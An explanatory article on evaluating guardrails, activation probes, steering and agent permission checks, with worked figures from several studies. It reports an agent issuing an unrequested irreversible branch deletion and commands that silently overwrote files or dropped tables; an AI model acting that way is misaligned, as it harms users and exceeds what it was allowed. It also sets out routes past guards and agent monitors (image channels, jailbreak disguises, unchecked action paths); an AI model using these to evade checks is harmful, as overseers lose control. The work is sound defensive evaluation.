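# What to check before deploying guardrails and other inference-time safety interventions

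## What is an inference-time safety intervention, and what does testing one involve?

An inference-time safety intervention is any mechanism that changes or stops a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without changing its weights, the numerical settings that training produced. "Inference" means running a trained model. Examples include a filter that rejects requests for help with a weapon, a check that stops an AI agent from deleting a database, and a small adjustment to a model's internal state that makes it less likely to refuse. Vendors and researchers often call the filters "guardrails".

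Developers make models safer through training too, usually before anyone adds a filter. Bai, Liu and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, separate the two approaches by reach: training shapes a model's default behaviour everywhere, while inference-time methods govern how that default plays out in a particular exchange. An operator can therefore change a filter when a policy changes, or run different filters in different countries, and leave the model alone. The same survey warns that runtime controls can be brittle without a sound model underneath. (It also counts pruning and unlearning as inference-time methods. Where those alter the weights, they fall outside the definition above.)

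A deployed system usually has at least two parts that can produce a refusal, the model and whatever its operator has put around it. This is much of the reason interventions are difficult to test.

### Following one request through a system

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed system in enough detail to trace a request through it. Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files on a user's computer. By default, it asks the user to approve these actions, and users accept 93% of the prompts, often without paying close attention. Auto mode replaces most of those approvals with automatic checks.

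Suppose the user types "clean up old branches", a request from Anthropic's incident log (a branch is a parallel version of a software project). An intervention can read the input and block it before the model processes it, but here it would find nothing wrong. The model then turns the text into activations, long lists of numbers that each of its layers computes for each token (a word or a piece of one). An intervention can read those numbers or alter them. It can also check the model's output, either as it streams or by holding it back until it is complete. Because this model is an agent, an intervention can also act on a proposed tool call, the command that the model asks the surrounding software to run. In the logged incident, the agent listed the remote branches, matched a pattern against their names and issued a delete command.

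The delete command is the only one that a check would have reason to block. Auto mode's classifier would block it because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot influence the decision. The output of each command then becomes new input, which a separate detector scans for prompt injection, or instructions planted in a file or web page to hijack the agent. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, similarly group guardrails by whether they act before the model, during its computation or after it.

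A tester has to find out which traffic reaches a check. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. But according to the engineering account, most actions never reach the classifier, including edits to files inside the project and calls to tools that cannot modify anything. The classifier's error rate therefore describes only the actions it reviews.

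### Guard models and activation probes

A guard model is a separate classifier that determines whether inputs, outputs or proposed actions can pass. Llama Guard is a well-known example. Some toolkits chain several detectors. For example, *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall as combining a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), a check against the agent's stated goal, and a scan for insecure code.

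What a guard reads limits what it can catch. An input guard, for example, cannot see the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents an output guard that gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsafe, so the system can stop the answer partway. Its developers found that a guard built on conventional training data had learned to classify the prompt and ignore the response. That guard handled only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe responses correctly, and the developers needed a second phase of training to fix the problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses a guard that reads the output together with the input, because some answers look innocent on their own.

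An activation probe does a similar job from inside the model. It is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its data. For activations x, the simplest version computes

s = σ(w·x + b)

where training has set the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the score s exceeds a threshold τ, the system acts. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe costs very little extra. A second language model of comparable capability, reading every exchange, could double the bill, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) offers an open framework of the same sort, whose probe estimates the intent of the query, the safety of the response and the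 risk of hallucination while the model is still writing.

Probes and guard models also work in sequence. The system that Kramár and colleagues describe lets requests with low probe scores through, flags those with high scores, and sends only those in between to a larger language model. The large model then handles less than 10% of cases, and the combination still misses fewer attacks than the large model does alone. Cunningham and colleagues use a first stage that needs little compute and escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, so it can raise many false alarms without turning away many users.

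### Activation steering

Steering changes the activations themselves. At a chosen layer, software replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + m·v

where v is a vector (a direction with a length) that stands for some behaviour, and the multiplier m sets how hard to push and which way. The other common form removes a direction from the activations.

To find v, one compares the model with itself on contrasting examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote pairs of prompts containing the same multiple-choice question. One prompt in each pair ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at that letter, subtracted, and averaged over all N pairs:

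v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour, and a⁻ is the activation for the opposite answer. The two prompts differ only in the final letter, so subtracting a⁻ from a⁺ removes most of what they share. If activations had only two entries, averages of (3, 1) for a⁺ and (1, 1) for a⁻ would give v = (2, 0). Steering with m = 0.5 would then add (1, 0), moving an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 4). Real activations have thousands of entries, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

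Steering can have a large effect. In a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with m = 1 and 0.56 with m = −1. Steering can also fail, as it did for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the average probability was 0.63 without steering and fell with steering in either direction. Large multipliers also made the model's writing worse, so the researchers kept to a modest range.

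Some designs steer only when needed. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a rule that uses one measurement, how far an activation already points towards refusal, to decide both whether to steer and how strongly. The rule adds a push proportional to the measurement when it is positive and adds nothing otherwise.

### Monitoring, then correcting

In many systems, a monitor detects a problem and a separate correction step then blocks, rewrites, regenerates, redirects or hands over to a person. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models with a safeguard that can either send the model a repair prompt and check the revised answer before releasing it, or return a fixed text. In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a guard holds an agent's final reply and judges it alongside the tool calls that led to it. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant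 for questions about university policy, in which software automatically corrects minor violations and rejects drafts with major ones.

When auto mode denies an action, it tells the agent to find a safer path, and after three denials in a row or twenty in a session it stops and asks the user. A monitor can correctly detect a danger and the correction step can still leave the user worse off, so testers need separate results for detection and correction.

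### Target property and control property

An intervention might aim to reduce over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The target property is the behaviour the intervention should change, here compliance with harmless requests like this one. The control property is a closely related behaviour it must leave unchanged, here refusal of requests that really are harmful. "Control" means something held constant, as in an experiment.

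The target and control properties need to be tested together because a model that answers everything, including harmful requests, never over-refuses. Designers can try to preserve the control property while building the vector. They can include harmful requests with proper refusals among the training examples, or compute separate directions for over-refusal and genuine refusal and remove from the over-refusal direction whatever the two share. With either method, they still have to measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

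Goyal and Daumé measure the effect of steering by subtracting the unsteered model's score from the steered model's score on each test. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a mean-difference vector raised compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 0.68 to 1.00, but lowered the safety score on harmful requests from 0.95 to 0.87. Reporting only the compliance score would have hidden that drop. Both results come from prompts similar to those used to build the vector, and checking whether the control property survives shifted prompts is a separate and harder test. General abilities such as fluency and arithmetic also need checking, though a model can keep them and still lose a safety behaviour.

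For a guard model, the roles are reversed. The target property is how the system responds to harmful requests, and the main control property is how readily it helps with acceptable ones.

### Error rates and thresholds

In a hypothetical test, a guard model screens 1,000 requests, of which reviewers have labelled 100 harmful and 900 acceptable. Requests that pass the guard go to the main model, which may still refuse them.

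| Request | Guard flags it | Guard passes it, model refuses | Guard passes it, model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 18 | 9 | 873 | 900 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful requests that the guard lets through. Here it is 15 plus 5 out of 100, or 20%. The false block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable requests that the guard flags, which is 18 out of 900, or 2%. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer. If every answer to a harmful request counts as harmful, this rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%.

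The miss rate measures the guard alone, while the harmful-compliance rate measures the guard and model together. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction but call the two rates "pass guardrail rate" and "attack success rate". Definitions of compliance also vary. Goyal and Daumé count a model as complying when its reply contains no refusal phrase. A reply without such a phrase can still be harmless, and they also report a separate harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2.

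Most monitors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Raising the threshold makes the guard flag fewer requests, both harmful and acceptable. In the example, it might then flag 60 harmful requests and 5 acceptable ones, for a miss rate of 40% and a false block rate of about 0.6%, but the detector would be no better or worse. A miss rate is therefore close to meaningless without the false block rate at the same threshold, since a guard that blocks everything misses nothing.

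Auto mode, a working product, illustrates the trade-off between blocking benign actions and missing dangerous ones. Its fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions in a separate set. The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged. With both stages running, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%, or about nine of 52 real actions.

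Operators often set the threshold to meet a target false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which their early classifiers refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. A flag rate is easy to collect because nobody has to label the traffic, but it counts correct and mistaken flags together and does not measure misses.

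### Comparing the system with the intervention on and off

To measure the effect of installing the guard, which none of the rates in the invented table shows, the tester has to run the same 100 harmful requests through the same model with the guard switched off. Suppose the model alone answers 12 of them. The guard then prevents 7 harmful answers, cutting the total from 12 to 5. It flagged 80 requests, but the model would have refused 73 of those anyway. If the model alone refuses 12 of the 900 acceptable requests, compared with 27 when the guard is on, the guard also adds 15 refusals.

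A score for the complete system cannot replace this comparison, because systems with very different guards can get the same score. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, gave an open model harmful requests in a format that two of three guards could not read. With no guard, 60% of the requests succeeded. One guard cut that to 2%, while the other two left it at 59% and 61%. On another model, which refuses most such requests unaided, only 6% succeeded in the same format with no guard, so a useless guard would have looked very effective if judged by the system's score alone.

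The same caution applies to an evaluation of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. According to Anthropic's account, relayed by the software developer Simon Willison, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. The evaluation tested the models and auto mode together, so measuring how much auto mode contributed would require running the same attempts with it off.

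Comparing results with and without an intervention also shows how much it increases refusals, running costs and response time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Wang and colleagues define a guardrail's delay as response time with it minus response time without it.

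How to switch an intervention off depends on its type. A guard that only blocks can record its verdicts while letting every answer through, and those records show the results both with and without blocking. Steering is off when m = 0. It is also worth testing random vectors of the same length as v, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) does, to see whether any vector of that size would have the same effect. Agents need whole sessions run with and without the intervention, because a blocked action changes what the agent does next. Model outputs vary from run to run, so with only one run per condition, a chance difference can look like an effect.

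If people would otherwise rely on another safeguard, the intervention should be compared with that safeguard. Anthropic considers auto mode's 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who had been skipping all permission checks, but arguably a regression for someone who had been carefully approving every action by hand.

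## Is the intervention itself producing the safety that is reported?

A score such as "91 of 100 harmful requests refused" includes both the guard's blocks and the refusals that come from the model's own training, and a buyer will probably credit the guard with all 91. Running the system with the guard off shows how much the guard adds, but not why it adds a lot or a little. The reason may be unrelated to how well the guard distinguishes harmful requests from acceptable ones.

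### Counting the guard's refusals separately

Zhang and colleagues looked for that reason by counting a guard's refusals separately from the model's. The count is nearly free for anyone who runs the system. When a guard of this type blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and never calls the model, so no request can appear in both counts. The researchers searched their stored replies for exact copies of that message, then used a language model to judge which of the other replies were refusals. A looser search would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks. The guard's share is then

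share = blocks / (blocks + model refusals)

The researchers placed WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, in front of two open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They kept the guard, the models and the underlying requests the same and varied what the guard received, using 100 harmful prompts in each condition.

| What WildGuard received | Blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
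|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| A disguised request, exactly as sent to the model | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

With InternVL3 and one kind of disguise, WildGuard blocked 28 requests and the model refused 34 of those that got through. WildGuard therefore accounted for 28 of the 62 requests stopped, or 45%. A conventional results table would have shown only the total.

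The guard prevented less harm than the 45% figure might suggest. Of the 34 refusals, 13 still went on to give some harmful content, and another 35 replies were harmful with no refusal, so 48 of the 100 requests produced a harmful answer with the guard, compared with 57 without it. With only 100 prompts, that difference of 9 could be due to chance. Based on these numbers, about 19 of the 28 blocked requests would not have produced a harmful answer even without the guard.

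Zhang and colleagues devised this analysis after collecting the data, which is usually a reason for caution. They then registered two predictions from it and tested them on 20 new conditions, and both held. When they collected the full data again, the counts were nearly the same. But the table covers only one guard and two fairly small models, which is too narrow a basis for expecting 45% elsewhere.

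### When the guard never receives the request

In the 0% condition, WildGuard received only the placeholder text that accompanied the image, and it let all 100 requests through. It blocked all 100 when the same kind of request arrived as plain text. Llama Guard 3, which also reads only text, blocked 81 requests in plain text and none in images. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts images, blocked 99 in both cases.

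The system's overall score barely reflects how much the guard contributes, because InternVL3 refuses most of these image requests on its own. The system refused 100 of 100 with GuardReasoner-VL in front of the model and 91 of 100 with a text-only guard. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guard produced none of the 91.

A guard that blocks nothing might be a bad detector. To test this, Zhang and colleagues sent acceptable requests through the same two channels, half of them ordinary and half from a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. The table gives the number blocked out of 100.

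| Guard | Channel | Harmful | Acceptable but suspicious-looking | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

On text, WildGuard blocked 87 more harmful requests than ordinary ones. On images, the gap was zero because the test software dropped each image before calling the guard, which then gave the same verdict to all 300 inputs. Even an inaccurate guard would have varied its verdicts if it had received the images. A lower threshold or more training data would not help. The operator needs a guard that accepts images, or a tool that converts them to text first.

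The acceptable requests also put a price on that fix. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 11 of 100 ordinary requests that arrived as images, and without that figure nobody could distinguish it from a guard that rejects nearly every image. (How often a guard errs on content it does receive is a separate matter, and prompts like these are a poor guide to real traffic.)

The same comparison is harder to interpret when the operator rents the guard as a hosted service, because zero blocks could mean that the service discarded the image or that it processed the image and failed to block it.

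Some interventions are designed to act on only some requests. ECSO, a defence for models that accept images, runs only when a request includes an image. It prompts the model to check whether its own answer is harmful. If the check flags the answer, ECSO has the model describe the image in words and write a new answer from the description. On 100 text-only requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO returned exactly the replies that the unprotected model had given. A results table could still list those requests as "defended by ECSO".

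### When the evaluator gives the guard too much

The 99% condition could never occur in a deployed system. Someone testing a guard against disguised requests has both the disguised version an attacker would send and the plain benchmark request it was made from. A deployed guard would receive only the disguised version. If the test software gives the guard the plain request, the guard no longer has to see through the disguise.

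When WildGuard received the plain requests, harmful answers fell to 1% in all four combinations of model and disguise. When it received the disguised requests that the attacker sent, the rate was between 25% and 48%. Compared with no guard, WildGuard actually reduced harmful answers by 9 to 20 percentage points, but testing it on the plain requests made the reduction look like 38 to 59. Someone who saw only the 1% figures would naturally conclude that WildGuard was good at spotting disguised requests.

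The correction reduced ECSO's apparent benefit more. In tests on hosted models, its largest drop in harmful answers shrank from 63 points to 3 and was no longer statistically significant. On the two open-weight models, ECSO had no significant benefit in any of four conditions once it received only what the attacker sent.

The plain text reduced harmful answers by changing the request that the model finally answered, not by helping ECSO detect harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this by supplying the plain text to one step at a time. Supplying it to the step that writes the replacement answer cut harmful answers by 18 and 26 points in the two conditions where the whole effect was large. Supplying it to the step where the model judges whether its answer is harmful made no detectable difference, although they had predicted that it would matter most there.

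This error does not affect every defence. SemanticSmooth rewrites a request several ways and chooses among the resulting answers by vote. On one model and one kind of disguise, it reduced harmful answers from 57% to 2% or 3%. The version of the request that its voting step received made little difference, because the rewriting provides the protection. It reduced harmful answers much less against the other kind of disguise, again under both versions. A tester therefore needs to know what an intervention does with its input before judging whether a test of it was fair.

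It is unclear how many published results have this problem. The standard code for ECSO builds every step from a single prompt field and cannot distinguish the two versions, so even a careful evaluator could copy it and get inflated results. Zhang and colleagues also inspected four other codebases and a widely used benchmark, which stores both versions side by side without labeling them. They found no other published figure inflated by the mix-up. Although there is only one confirmed case, the problem takes little effort to rule out.

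### Which of an agent's actions does a check cover?

Agents have a version of the missing-image problem. An agent can act in many ways, but a check can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where the operator placed it.

An agent's decision can take effect through many paths, such as a call to a remote tool, a new process or a direct network connection. *guardscope* is a tool for measuring how many of these paths a check covers. Its developers listed 15 paths and worked out which ones a check would cover in each of eight arrangements, including one with no check. Four of the arrangements illustrate the trade-off.

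| Where the check sits | Paths always checked, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | The full content of each tool request |
| A gateway that also carries local tool traffic | 3 | The full content of each tool request |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 | File paths and network addresses, without the tool or session they belong to |

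The kernel is the core program that controls access to files, processes and the network. A check there can observe nearly everything the agent does, but it has little information about the purpose of each action and also picks up activity from unrelated programs. Most of the existing products the developers classified use the narrower placements.

Five of the 15 paths escape every placement except the kernel-level one, so an operator can't cover them by combining the others. One of the five is a background process that keeps running after its original command has finished.

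These figures come from analysing the designs. To take measurements, guardscope replays 15 fixed actions through real agent software without a language model, so every run contains the same actions. A sensor in the kernel records what happened, and guardscope compares that record with the control's log. It labels an action "checked" if the control evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect without being evaluated, and "prevented" if something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, stopped it.

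The kernel-level run fell well short of what the design would allow. ActPlane, the control in that run, allowed six actions, denied one and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. It missed the tool calls because it monitors only certain kinds of kernel event. A run that combined the agent's permission system with a gateway checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions. Based on these counts, the two setups together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but no run combined them.

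The 15 test actions exercise only four of the 15 paths, so most of the analysis has not been tested directly. An action that guardscope counts as checked may still have received the wrong decision, because guardscope measures only whether a control had the opportunity to intervene.

Coverage figures for systems in use vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files, which auto mode exempts. The agent often used these edits to achieve what a shell command would have done. The share might differ in ordinary work, but the result shows that "low-risk" categories can include consequential actions.

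According to Anthropic, users can also write rules that always allow particular tools, and actions under those rules skip the classifier. Auto mode drops rules known to permit arbitrary code execution, but two people running the same product can still have different coverage.

IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reports a much smaller gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, with less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. This figure is a share of traffic, so it can't be compared with a count of action paths or state-changing actions. The unmonitored traffic is also unlikely to resemble the rest, because it is concentrated in custom and local set-ups.

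A check can review an action and still be unable to assess some of its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command that the user had requested. In one, a compiled deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes trying the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed that the file shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was reason enough to block the command. The report added little overhead, with a median approval time of 3.2 seconds against 3.3 without it, and a cost per task of $0.019 against $0.017. Two selected cases can't show how common such commands are, but a simple coverage count would have listed both as checked.

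### Does the source matter if the whole system is safe?

One can reasonably argue that the operator should judge the complete system by its harmful-compliance rate and leave the breakdown by component to engineers. A harmful answer does the same damage whichever component failed to stop it, and a refusal protects people equally well whether it came from the guard or the model.

A component's score can also mislead operators about the safety of the whole system. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 19 of 100 harmful text requests, but InternVL3 refused 15 of those 19. An operator who rejected this combination because of the guard's miss rate would have overlooked the model's own refusals. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system may be safe even if its guard contributes nothing.

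The argument holds as long as the system stays the same. Zhang and colleagues put the same guards in front of two models, so their results also show what happens when the model changes. The table gives the number of harmful answers per 100 requests.

| Guard | Text, InternVL3 | Text, Pixtral | Images, InternVL3 | Images, Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 45 | 8 | 60 |
| WildGuard | 0 | 0 | 7 | 59 |
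| Llama Guard 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 61 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose an operator runs InternVL3 behind WildGuard and measures 7 harmful answers per 100 image requests. If the operator replaces InternVL3 with Pixtral, the rate rises to 59, although WildGuard's verdicts stay the same. With GuardReasoner-VL as the guard, the same replacement raises the rate from 0 to 2. The two systems' harm rates were only 7 points apart before the switch, but the operator could have seen from the block counts, 0 for WildGuard and 99 for GuardReasoner-VL, that the WildGuard system depended entirely on its model.

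Replacing one developer's model with another's is more drastic than most updates, so a jump of 52 points is not a forecast of what a typical update would do. But operators who use hosted models don't always choose when the model changes. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their measurements on different days, harmful-answer rates moved by up to 10 points, with a median change of 2 points. A vendor also retired one of the models before they could finish testing it.

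The complete system's score is the right number for a decision about a particular model and guard. It can't support a vendor's claim that the guard will make other models safe, and an operator who changes the model or the guard has to measure again.

### What to measure and record

The baseline without the guard has to cover each input channel separately, with both acceptable and harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated image to harmless requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals rose from 3% to 63% with no added guard. Someone who compared text requests without the guard to image requests with it would have wrongly attributed that 60-point increase to the guard.

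The results should report separate counts for guard blocks, model refusals, harmful answers and all other replies, along with the number of replies that both refuse and give harmful content. Hosted models may need another category for replies blocked by the provider's own filter. For one type of disguised request, Anthropic's filter returned empty replies to between 82% and 93% of prompts, whichever defence the researchers had added, and their judge counted those as refusals. The operator should publish these counts, because an outside auditor sees only the final reply and has to infer which component wrote it. Steering leaves no block message to count, so its effect has to be measured by comparing results with steering on and off.

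The test log should also record the exact input the guard received at every step and any condition that determines whether the guard runs. Evaluation data should keep the plain request and the version an attacker would send in separate, labelled fields. One of the detectors whose code Zhang and colleagues inspected already does this.

For an agent, the report needs a coverage figure that states what it counts and a list of the paths the check can't evaluate. It helps to confirm that the check works before counting anything. guardscope starts each run with an action that the policy must deny and begins measuring only after the control refuses it, because software may not enforce its rules as soon as it starts. Any error rate should appear next to the coverage figure. In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier reviewed 160 of the 253 actions, so its own error rate doesn't cover the other 93.

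## Does related safe behaviour survive when prompts change?

Comparing a system with its intervention on and off measures the effect only on the tested prompts, and users will send others. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from steering. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model described earlier, a vector that reduced over-refusal also lowered the safety score on ordinary harmful requests by 8 points. When Goyal and Daumé combined harmful requests with jailbreak prompts, the vector lowered the score by 15 points, from 0.92 to 0.77.

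### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé use "specificity" to mean the extent to which an intervention changes only its target. They divide it into three requirements and score each as a change from the unsteered model, so a negative score means a decline.

General specificity covers abilities unrelated to the target. The tests for it were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and a measure of fluency. Control specificity covers the control property on prompts similar to those that produced the vector, and robust specificity covers the same property on shifted prompts.

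Robust specificity is easily confused with generalisation, which researchers have studied more. Generalisation means that the intended effect carries over to new prompts. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a mean-difference vector raised compliance by 8 points on harmless requests from the benchmark that supplied its training examples, and by 15 points on harmless requests from a different benchmark. The effect generalised, but those scores don't measure how the model responds to harmful requests. Good generalisation might even be a warning sign, because a vector that raises compliance on unfamiliar harmless requests may also raise it on unfamiliar harmful ones.

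Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Two included tests of a control property, one of them only partial. None included such tests on shifted prompts.

### The over-refusal experiment

The experiment covered four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and five steering methods. Four add a vector and differ in how they find it. DiffMean subtracts average activations, LinearProbe takes the weights of a classifier, SSV adjusts the vector until the model becomes more likely to produce the example answers, and ReFT-r1 combines the LinearProbe and SSV approaches. The fifth, PartialOR, separates over-refusal from genuine refusal as described earlier and removes the over-refusal direction from the model's activations.

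Goyal and Daumé built each vector from 256 examples and tuned it on another 100. They chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and with harmful ones. The tuning therefore penalised failures to refuse ordinary harmful requests, but not adversarial ones. Each evaluation used 500 test queries, except the one on shifted prompts, which combined each of 25 jailbreak prompts with each of 100 harmful requests to make 2,500 adversarial instances. The safety score is 1 minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, averaged over three runs.

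DiffMean on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave these safety scores.

| | Familiar harmful prompts | Harmful prompts with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Steering on | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Change | −0.04 | −0.28 |

The 4-point loss on familiar prompts and the changes in MMLU, GSM8K and fluency were not statistically significant. To a developer who ran only these tests, the vector would have seemed to reduce over-refusal with almost no side effects.

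All four scores are necessary. The jailbreaks cost the unsteered model 42 points by themselves, so someone who tested only the steered model would see a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 and might blame steering for all 66 points. Steering accounts for 28 of the points lost on jailbreak prompts, which is 24 more than it costs on familiar ones. If every answer counts as simply safe or harmful, 28 points means about 700 more harmful answers among the 2,500. (Those 2,500 prompts contain only 25 different jailbreaks, so they are less varied than the number suggests.)

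Safety on jailbreak prompts fell in all 20 combinations of method and model. The table shows each model's range across the five methods.

| Model | Jailbreak safety, steering off | Change on familiar prompts | Change on jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.55 | −0.10 to +0.01 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | −0.03 to +0.05 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 0.92 | −0.08 to +0.01 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
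| Gemma 2B | 0.60 | +0.04 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Goyal and Daumé describe the losses on Llama 8B as a "35%-55% drop". Those percentages are relative to the unsteered score of 0.55, so the losses are 19 to 30 points.

Gemma's results are perhaps the most problematic for conventional testing. All five methods raised its safety score on familiar harmful prompts by 4 points but lowered it on jailbreak prompts by at least 10 points.

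The designers' precautions made little difference. Goyal and Daumé built the four vector-adding methods twice, once with harmful requests and proper refusals among the examples and once without, and DiffMean lowered Llama 8B's score on jailbreak prompts by 28 points both times. PartialOR, which is designed to protect proper refusals, raised Qwen's score on familiar harmful prompts by 5 points but lowered its score on jailbreak prompts by 12. SSV on Qwen had the smallest loss in the table, 5 points, but it barely reduced over-refusal and cut the model's MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33.

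### The same pattern without an attacker

Jailbreaks may be an extreme kind of shift, but Goyal and Daumé also ran a second experiment in which nobody attacks the model. The target property was following a supplied document when it contradicts what the model learned in training, which is useful for a system that looks things up before answering. The control property was answering correctly from memory when there is no document. For the shifted prompts, they supplied a document on a related subject that did not answer the question. For example, when the model was asked who won the 1994 American college basketball championship, it also received a sentence about who won in 1996.

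With DiffMean, Llama 8B gave the document's answer 52% of the time, up from 35%. Its accuracy without a document barely changed, from 49% to 48%. But with an irrelevant document, its accuracy fell from 46% to 25%, and Qwen's fell from 25% to 4%. All 20 combinations of method and model lost 10 to 25 points on the irrelevant documents.

The vectors seem to have made the models rely on whatever text came with the question, relevant or not. In ordinary use, a search tool returning a page about the wrong year would be enough to trigger this error.

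### Why a vector might do this

Goyal and Daumé attribute the losses on jailbreak prompts to overlapping representations. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever its activation has a positive value along some direction. An openly harmful request has a value of 5, while a harmless request that looks suspicious and a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak both have a value of 1. Adding a steering vector that lowers every value by 2 moves the suspicious-looking request to −1, so the model answers it, as intended. The openly harmful request drops to 3, and the model still refuses it. But the disguised request also drops to −1, so the model answers that too. Steering along this direction cannot separate two requests with the same value, whatever strength is used.

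The researchers looked for such an overlap by recording activations for harmless, suspicious-looking, harmful and jailbreak prompts, then reducing each activation to two numbers for plotting. In the plots, adding a jailbreak moved harmful requests towards the harmless ones. This fits the explanation, but reducing an activation to two numbers discards most of its information, and the researchers did not test whether changing the overlap changed the losses.

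### Vectors built for other purposes

A vector meant to make a model refuse less is an obvious safety risk. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) instead studied vectors for nine other traits, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights, which they built with the contrastive method described earlier. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured the harmful-compliance rate, which they call the attack success rate. They sent the harmful requests either unchanged or with one of two simple kinds of adversarial prompt.

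On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With adversarial prompts, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points, and the largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall 50. Li and colleagues report these changes with percentage signs, but they are percentage points, calculated by subtracting one rate from another. From a starting rate of 4%, a rise of 57 points would give 61%, while a relative rise of 57% would give about 6%.

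A trait's name did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect attacks. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems, which few developers would want, or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful. The LGBTQ rights vector also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models, so at least part of its apparent safety probably came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

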